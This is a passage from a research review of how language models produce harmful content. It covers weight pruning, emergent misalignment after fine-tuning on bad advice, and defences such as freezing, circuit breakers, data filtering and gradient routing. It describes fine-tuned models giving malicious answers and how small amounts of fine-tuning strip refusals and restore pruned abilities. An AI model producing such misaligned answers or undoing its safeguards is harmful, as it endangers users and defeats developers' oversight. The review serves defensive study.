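Pruning seems to block the generalisation and leave the learning intact. This seems odd, because B-TAP chose the weights for supporting bad advice, yet a model without them learns to give bad advice equally well. One possible explanation is that a model can learn the behaviour either by learning to give harmful advice in general or by learning to give bad answers to medical questions only. The deleted weights might be needed only for the first.

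The evidence that pruning blocks generalisation is incomplete. A rating from 0 to 10 can hide differences between models once both give plainly bad advice, and pruning might only delay the spread of misalignment to other subjects. Researchers could record the training loss and the misalignment rate throughout a longer run. If the pruned model reached a training loss as low as the unpruned model's and stayed aligned on other subjects however long training lasted, it would have found a narrow solution.

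Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary training rarely arrives at a solution that fits the bad examples and stays better aligned elsewhere. When they varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning, no strong run had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

Soligo and colleagues did find narrow solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

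KL = Σ p log(p / q)

In one common form, p is the probability that the original model gives to a possible next token, q is the probability from the model in training, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. (This q is not B-TAP's cut-off.) If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new one gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. If the probabilities are unchanged, the divergence is zero. Applying the penalty to text on other subjects discourages the model from changing its behaviour there. Without the penalty, training favours the general solution, which Soligo and colleagues found to be more efficient and more stable. Pruning might have the same effect as the penalty by making the general solution harder to reach.

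### Harmful-generation weights have little effect

If emergent misalignment depended on the weights that support harmful answers, deleting those weights should prevent it. Orgad and colleagues took the models they had pruned for harmful generation and fine-tuned them on each of the three advice datasets. The pruning reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than deleting the weights chosen using the bad advice.

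This limits how far harmful generation can be called "unified". Malware and hate speech may depend on the same weights when a model answers harmful requests, but a model that gives malicious answers to a bored user depends largely on different weights.

The two deletions sometimes differed in size. In both Qwen models, the settings for emergent misalignment selected more candidates, protected fewer weights, or did both, which could explain some of the difference in effect. In Llama, the cut-offs for extreme sports and financial advice were the same as those for harmful answers, so those two comparisons are fairer.

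The usual objection to random deletion as a control is that it does too little general damage to the model. Deleting the harmful-generation weights does more damage than random deletion but still mostly failed to stop misalignment from spreading, which helps answer that objection.

Relearning is a more serious problem. Training on 30 harmful examples restored most of a pruned model's harmful answers, and here the models were trained on 5,000 examples of bad advice. That training might have rebuilt the ability to generate harmful content, which could then have contributed to the misalignment. The same 5,000 examples did not undo the deletion of the emergent-misalignment weights, which is some evidence against this, but one mechanism may be easier to rebuild than the other. To check for relearning, researchers could take the models pruned for harmful generation and, after the bad-advice training,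 test them on harmful requests with refusal disabled. If these models still couldn't write harmful answers but gave misaligned answers to innocent questions, relearning would not explain the result.

The reverse experiment, deleting the emergent-misalignment weights and then testing the model's answers to harmful requests, would be just as useful. If those answers didn't change, the two forms of misbehaviour would show a double dissociation.

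Behavioural evidence had already suggested that emergent misalignment differs from compliance with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models refused harmful requests much more often than models fine-tuned to comply with them, but gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model malicious without making it obey malicious users, and vice versa.

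### What changed between the versions

Orgad and colleagues reasoned that alignment training packs the weights for harmful capabilities together, so fine-tuning that engages those weights in one subject can cause harmful behaviour in all subjects. They wrote in the April abstract that "this compression explains emergent misalignment". As support, they reported that "pruning harm generation weights in a narrow domain" substantially reduces the misalignment. In the preprint's discussion, they went further and called emergent misalignment a direct consequence of the compression.

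The phrase "harm generation weights" was misleading. The April version describes the same three steps as the revised one, with weights chosen from answers about medicine, sports or money. The experiment showed that emergent misalignment depends on a sparse set of weights, but the abstract equated that set with a different one, the weights that B-TAP selects from answers to harmful requests.

The revised abstract omits both the explanation and the phrase. It says the analysis extends to emergent misalignment and identifies "a sparse set of parameters contributing to it", with substantial overlap between fine-tuning domains. The introduction calls emergent misalignment "another, distinct alignment failure". The revised version also includes the test with harmful-generation weights, and its appendix treats compliance with harmful requests and emergent misalignment as two apparently separate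 phenomena.

The parallel between the two kinds of misbehaviour remains, since both depend on few weights, and in both cases the weights found with one subject usually matter for others. However, the study no longer includes a causal explanation connecting the two. Its conference listings still contain the old account. The ICML listing carries the April abstract, and the ICLR listing of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism* also presents compression as the explanation.

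### Personas and directions

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, explain emergent misalignment by features in a model's activations that respond to kinds of character. On their account, the model has learned from its training text how many sorts of people write, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice strengthens the features for a malicious character, and the model then answers questions on every subject as that character would. In April, Orgad and colleagues offered the compression of weights as a structural basis for this finding. The weak effect of harmful-generation weights removes most of the support for that link, although the weights chosen from bad advice could still provide such a basis.

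Soligo and colleagues look for directions in the model's activations. If fine-tuning on different bad examples moves the activations the same way, one direction may be enough to describe the shared misalignment. Zhang and colleagues measured how narrow fine-tuning shifted the activations on training prompts and on the unrelated evaluation questions. The two sets of shifts were similar, with moderate to high overlap between the subspaces they occupied. This would help to explain why misalignment spreads beyond the training topic, because training on medical questions moves the activations for other questions in much the same way.

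Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, predicted the alignment scores of its answers afterwards. Training on bad advice evidently acts on differences between questions that the model already represents. This fits the pruning result, in which deleting weights before the fine-tuning changed how far the misalignment later spread.

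A loss of honesty seems to explain some of emergent misalignment, but not all of it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that financial training lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Steering the misaligned model along an honesty direction taken from the original model raised the score to 79.4 or 74.6 percent, depending on the steering method. Both scores are higher than the original model's, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7 percent to 24.2 or 20.8 percent.

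The result does not establish the researchers' inference that the bad training left the honesty direction unrotated. If training had rotated the direction by 45 degrees, a push along the old direction would still have about 71 percent of its length along the new one, and could easily have improved the answers. Extracting the direction again from the misaligned model and measuring the angle between the old and new directions would test this directly.

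In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2026) look for directions in a model's weights. They fine-tune one copy of the model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. The result is a direction with one number for every weight. They report preliminary evidence that when fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment, it changes the weights in a way that resembles an "evil" direction found by this method.

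That sounds closer to B-TAP than the activation studies are, but it measures something very different. Suppose a direction has eight billion numbers of equal size, and someone sets 80,000 of them to zero, which is 0.001 percent. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions is

√(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 0.999995

Comparing directions would barely detect the change, even if the misalignment could not spread without those 80,000 weights. Both findings can be right, because Fierro and Roger measure where training moves the whole model, while B-TAP looks for the few existing weights that the result depends on.

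The accounts could therefore describe successive steps of one process, and an experiment could test their order. Researchers would delete the emergent-misalignment weights, train the model on bad advice, and record the persona features while it answered unrelated questions. If the features for a malicious character stayed inactive, that would suggest the deleted weights normally help activate them. If the features became active but the answers were still benign, that would suggest the weights act later, when the model turns the character into text.

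## What the findings imply for safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning mostly teaches models to refuse. Orgad and colleagues argue that developers should also act on the weights that produce harmful answers, so that a model whose refusal fails still can't produce a usable one. They call this research direction mechanistic alignment and want it to complement ordinary alignment training. They describe their results as "insight rather than a deployable defense". Practical use would require testing the method on larger models, limiting how much it damages answers on harmless related subjects such as financial advice, and fitting it into a developer's other training.

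A useful defence also has to survive later fine-tuning. Developers and their customers often fine-tune models, mostly for harmless reasons, and that training could undo the pruning as well as weaken the model's refusals.

### Harmless training after pruning

Orgad and colleagues tested this with Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They trained pruned and unpruned copies of each model on it for one pass, then gave them plain harmful requests from HEx-PHI. These are the average StrongREJECT scores over three runs:

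| Model | Unpruned | Pruned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

The pruned copies were less harmful in every case, but the reduction was much smaller in the largest model. That reduction of 0.07 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the true reduction could be close to zero or about twice as large.

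The training method makes recovery possible. The researchers trained rank-128 adapters, each of which adds 128 column-times-row products to a matrix. These can change every position in the matrix, including those that B-TAP set to zero, so even harmless training can make pruned weights nonzero again. However, training on Dolly doesn't specifically reward harmful answers.

The protection shrank as models grew, but this comparison covers only three models from two families, and size isn't the only difference between them. The share of weights eligible for deletion under B-TAP was also smaller in the Qwen models than in Llama. It would be alarming if the protection kept shrinking with size, since the most capable models have far more than 32 billion weights.

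Pruning had also left more of the ability in the 32-billion-weight model. With refusal disabled and an answer already begun, that model scored 0.46 after pruning, compared with 0.35 for Llama and 0.13 for the smaller Qwen model. Dolly training weakens refusal, so it may have exposed the ability that pruning had left. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama had more of the ability left than the smaller Qwen model but scored lower after the training. Perhaps Llama's refusals, which pruning had strengthened, survived the training better.

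Pruning protects larger models about as well as smaller ones against some attacks. With 256-example many-shot prompts, it reduced harmfulness by 44 percent in Llama, 93 percent in the smaller Qwen model and 95 percent in the larger one. With prompts that combined translation and a role-play instruction, it reduced harmfulness by over 99 percent in all three. Any problem caused by size seems to involve further training.

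Researchers could prune Qwen models of several sizes until they all had the same harmfulness score with refusal disabled, train them on the harmless Dolly dataset, and measure that score again. A larger rise in the bigger models would mean that harmless training rebuilds harmful generation more readily in them. If the score didn't rise in any of them, training on Dolly would only have weakened refusal.

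### Freezing the weights behind refusal

Developers could instead try to preserve refusal, by freezing the weights it depends on while the rest of the model trains. Wei and colleagues tried this in 2024 with Llama-2-7B-chat. They trained it on 10, 50 or 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, and froze the weights that scored highest for safety. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model then failed to refuse:

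| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped only when the training was very brief. Training on 100 examples removed most of the model's refusals even with two thirds of its weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training created new routes around the frozen weights. Many weights remained available for this because they ranked weights row by row. Even at the highest setting, about 1,300 weights in a row of 4,096 could still change.

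In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) argue that safety alignment mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, which should need only a small part of the network. They pruned whole neurons and channels, each with thousands of weights, and found that 1.3 to 1.4 percent of these units served safety alone. A much larger group of "complex" units, about 70 percent of the total in Llama-2-7B-chat, served both safety and general ability.

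They then fine-tuned two models on harmless data. In one condition they froze the safety units and the most important complex units, about 7.5 percent of the model. In the other they froze the safety units and all the complex ones. GPT-4 judged how many answers to HEx-PHI requests were highly harmful:

| Model and training data | Before training | Nothing frozen | 7.5% frozen | All safety and complex units frozen |
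|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

Freezing units prevented more than half of the damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca in Llama 2, but only about a fifth in Llama 3. The models with frozen units trained for twice as many passes over the new data so that they would fit it as well as the others did.

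The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the training they were defending against weakened refusals far more in one study than in the other. Both trained Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca and looked for refusal phrases in its answers to AdvBench requests. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the model failed to refuse 94 percent of requests after training on 100 examples. In Li and Kim's, ordinary training raised that share from 0.2 to 5.3 percent, and freezing 7.5 percent of the model reduced it to 3.0 percent. Freezing can apparently limit a small loss of refusals but can't stop training that would otherwise remove nearly all of them.

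Training on very few examples may be especially damaging. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), narrower training data strengthens a "rebound force" that erodes alignment. Freezing whole neurons may also leave training fewer ways to bypass the frozen parts than freezing scattered weights does. Separating these explanations would require comparing both kinds of freezing under the same training.

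Li and Kim's last row can be roughly compared with the pruning results, since both studies trained a Llama model with eight billion weights on Dolly and tested it on HEx-PHI. Freezing made the rate of harmful answers 24 or 37 percent lower than it would have been, while pruning made the average harmfulness score 88 percent lower. This gives some support to acting on harmful generation directly. But the studies used different versions of Llama, different judges and different training settings, and pruning lowered the score by only 32 percent in the larger Qwen model.

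### Protecting or restoring refusal in other ways

Refusal also depends heavily on the first few words of an answer, so developers can protect those words instead of the weights. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposes a fine-tuning loss that limits changes to the model's probabilities for the opening tokens while letting the probabilities for later tokens adapt to the new task.

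Other researchers repair refusal after fine-tuning has weakened it. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), fine-tuning raised a model's rate of harmful responses from 0 to 96 percent. The researchers had already extracted a simple component of what the model learned in alignment training, and reattaching it restored the model's safety without further training.

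*HyperSafe* (2026) automates this kind of repair with a second network that generates a safety component for each fine-tuned model at runtime. For fine-tuned models not used to train the second network, the rate of harmful output was 0.0 percent on AdvBench and below 0.8 percent on HEx-PHI. One second network can serve every fine-tuned version of the same underlying model. The safety component works only while it stays attached, so the method suits a company that runs the models itself.

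Repairs this simple fit the view that refusal is a small gate in front of other abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evidence, cautions that finding localised components for refusal suggests some refusal is modular, but doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. This is consistent with the results from the later OLMo checkpoints, where alignment training seemed to change harmful generation as well as refusal.

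### Disrupting harmful answers through activations

Two years before B-TAP, Zou and colleagues (2024) proposed circuit breakers, which also aim to stop a model from producing harmful text after its refusal has failed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which used the method as a baseline, explains that it trains low-rank adapters at several layers. The training aims to keep the model's activations unchanged on harmless examples and to make them perpendicular to their original values on harmful ones. The later layers then receive activations they can't use, so the harmful answer should become incoherent however the attacker got it started.

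O'Brien and colleagues also combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to bring out unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite this. Overall, the combination performed about as well as circuit breaking alone, but it tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better.

Yousefpour and colleagues introduced a related defence, representation bending, in 2025. Orgad and colleagues group it with methods that build on task vectors. A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, treated as a direction in which researchers can shift all of them.

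All of these methods can change many weights slightly, whereas B-TAP sets a few to zero. But like B-TAP, they start from a finished model that has already learned how to write harmful answers.

Orgad and colleagues cite two later studies that found circuit breakers and similar defences less robust than their developers had reported: Schwinn and Geisler's *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) and Qi and colleagues' *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Both came out before representation bending, which still needs equally hard tests. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the wider literature on tamper resistance in models and concluded that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo existing techniques.

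One possible reason for this fragility is that making activations perpendicular to their old values need not destroy any information. Rotating the vector (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the original, but rotating it back recovers the original exactly. If circuit breaking does something like this, a little fine-tuning could adapt the later layers to use the new activations. This would parallel the quick recovery of pruned models after fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples.

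### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can avoid this problem by never teaching the model the dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering out text related to biological threats, then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a blocklist of terms that another language model compiled from 24,453 documents about hazardous biology. It keeps documents that contain fewer than two of these terms, which made up more than 90 percent of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier removes any remaining documents that it classifies as hazardous. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the model.

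The researchers also tried a stronger filter that skips the classifier and rejects everything the blocklist catches. It removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage.

The researchers tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. The models did poorly on it, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as the best post-training defences in the comparison.

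Filtering gives much stronger protection than anyone has shown for pruning, but the two methods protect against different things. Filtering removes facts, so an attacker has to teach them to the model again, whereas pruning leaves many of them in place.

The two approaches might therefore compensate for each other's failures. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, for example from a search tool, and that circuit breaking helped against this. None of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and documents in the prompt. Nobody has reported testing B-TAP on a filtered model. This would be worth trying because B-TAP is supposed to impair a model's ability to assemble supplied facts into a harmful answer.

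Filtering training data is also less useful against harms that require no special knowledge. A model can learn to write hate speech or threats from ordinary text, and no filter could remove every insult and stereotype without removing a lot of legitimate writing. Deleting weights identified using examples of one kind of harm usually reduces other kinds too, whereas filtering out biology text does not protect against malware.

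Filtering harmful material out of the training data also removes understanding that pruning mostly preserves. A model trained without any text about dangerous pathogens would have trouble explaining the risk they pose or recognising a disguised request about them.

### Training dangerous knowledge into removable weights

Data filters miss some hazardous documents and flag some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier is set to catch 98 percent of hazardous biology documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. A less cautious setting would flag less harmless text but miss more hazardous text.

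Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a developer train a model on dangerous text and later remove what it learned from that text. Before training, the developer reserves some weights for the dangerous subject and makes the model store its knowledge of that subject there. Setting those weights to zero after training removes the knowledge. B-TAP also sets weights to zero, but it has to search a finished model for the right ones.

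Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In their largest experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to make its knowledge of biology removable. SGTM treats an article differently depending on its label:

| Article | Weights that predict the text | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
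| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Uncertain | All | All |

The first rule keeps biology out of the general weights. The second trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them later does little damage. The reserved share can be small. In a separate experiment with stories in English and Spanish, the researchers set aside one attention head in 32 and 64 of every 2,048 MLP units for Spanish, or about 3 percent of each.

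Labelling errors do less harm under SGTM than under filtering. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. Under SGTM, unlabelled examples of the target subject still mostly changed the reserved weights in experiments, probably because those weights already predict such text well and training tends to build on them. Less of the target knowledge leaked into the general weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, although even the largest model was tiny.

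The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology and counted how many tokens each needed to match an ordinary model's performance on the subject:

| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles only | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
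| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM comes much closer than B-TAP to the ideal of unlearning. After the deletion, the SGTM model relearned biology as slowly as a model trained without any of the four subjects. But SGTM needed about 6 percent more computation to reach the same performance on general text, and in the bilingual experiment its English was slightly worse than that of a model trained on filtered data.

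In July 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extended the idea to several subjects at once. The method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), puts knowledge of each subject into its own removable module during a single training run. A developer could then include the virology module only for vetted virologists. The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

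GRAM removed and retained these abilities about as well as filtering the data for each version separately. When only part of the dangerous text was labeled, GRAM removed the abilities far better than filtering did. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, it isolated the abilities better as model size increased. Pruning seemed to show the opposite trend in the Dolly experiment, but GRAM has an advantage there because it sets where the knowledge will go before the model learns it.

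The most recent study, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), applies gradient routing after pretraining. The researchers freeze a pretrained model and route unwanted behaviour into adapters, which they can then remove. They used models of up to 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. The only earlier test in reinforcement learning used a model with 273,000 weights in a five-by-five grid world. The new study is also more realistic in that the monitors labelling the bad behaviour have systematic blind spots, not just random errors.

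This method is the closest of these to safety fine-tuning as developers practise it, but it can't simply replace B-TAP. Removing an adapter removes only what the model learned while the adapter was training. A pretrained model can already write harmful answers, so a developer who wanted to make that ability removable would have to start routing during pretraining. The developer would also struggle to define which examples to route, because harmful answers share so much with ordinary instructions.

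### Comparing the options

The methods remove different things, and what fine-tuning has to restore differs accordingly:

| Method | What it protects or removes | What fine-tuning does | Loss of benign ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing safety weights | Protects refusal | 100 harmless examples removed most refusals in one study; freezing slowed milder erosion in another | None from the freezing itself, but new tasks may take longer to learn |
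| B-TAP | Removes part of harmful generation | 30 harmful examples restore most of it; harmless data restores or exposes some | Weaker instruction-following and more refusals on nearby harmless subjects |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupt harmful generation | Several hundred steps or fewer can undo such defences | Depends on how well the harmless training examples cover ordinary use |
| Data filtering | Keeps out knowledge of a subject | Filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens | None seen in unrelated abilities, but harmless knowledge of the subject goes too |
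| Gradient routing (SGTM) | Removes knowledge of a subject | Relearning took 92 million tokens, as with strict filtering | Slightly worse general performance for the same computation |

Protection lasts longer when the developer intervenes earlier, at least in these experiments. This is probably because fine-tuning needs very little data to reconnect or redirect what a model already knows, but has to teach it missing facts from scratch.

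The figures don't give an exact ranking of the defences, because the models range from 254 million to 32 billion weights. The tests also differ, with some measuring refusal and others harmful writing or factual knowledge. So do the attacks, some of which fine-tune the model on textbooks and others on harmful answers. A fair comparison would apply each defence to copies of the same model, give every attacker the same data and number of steps, and record refusal, harmful generation and knowledge throughout.

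The best choice also depends on who can train the model. A company that keeps its weights private can limit how customers fine-tune the model, check the result and restore refusal if it has weakened, so even a fairly shallow defence may be useful. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can eventually undo its safeguards by training it further, so the practical aim for open models is to make this difficult. On present evidence, filtering and gradient routing do this much better than pruning.

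Pruning could still help developers choose how to train a model. If harmful generation becomes separable mainly during preference training, as the OLMo checkpoints suggest, developers could run B-TAP on checkpoints from different training recipes and keep the recipes that separate harmful generation most cleanly. They would also need to check that the separation survives further fine-tuning, since harmful generation that is easy to remove may also be easy to restore.
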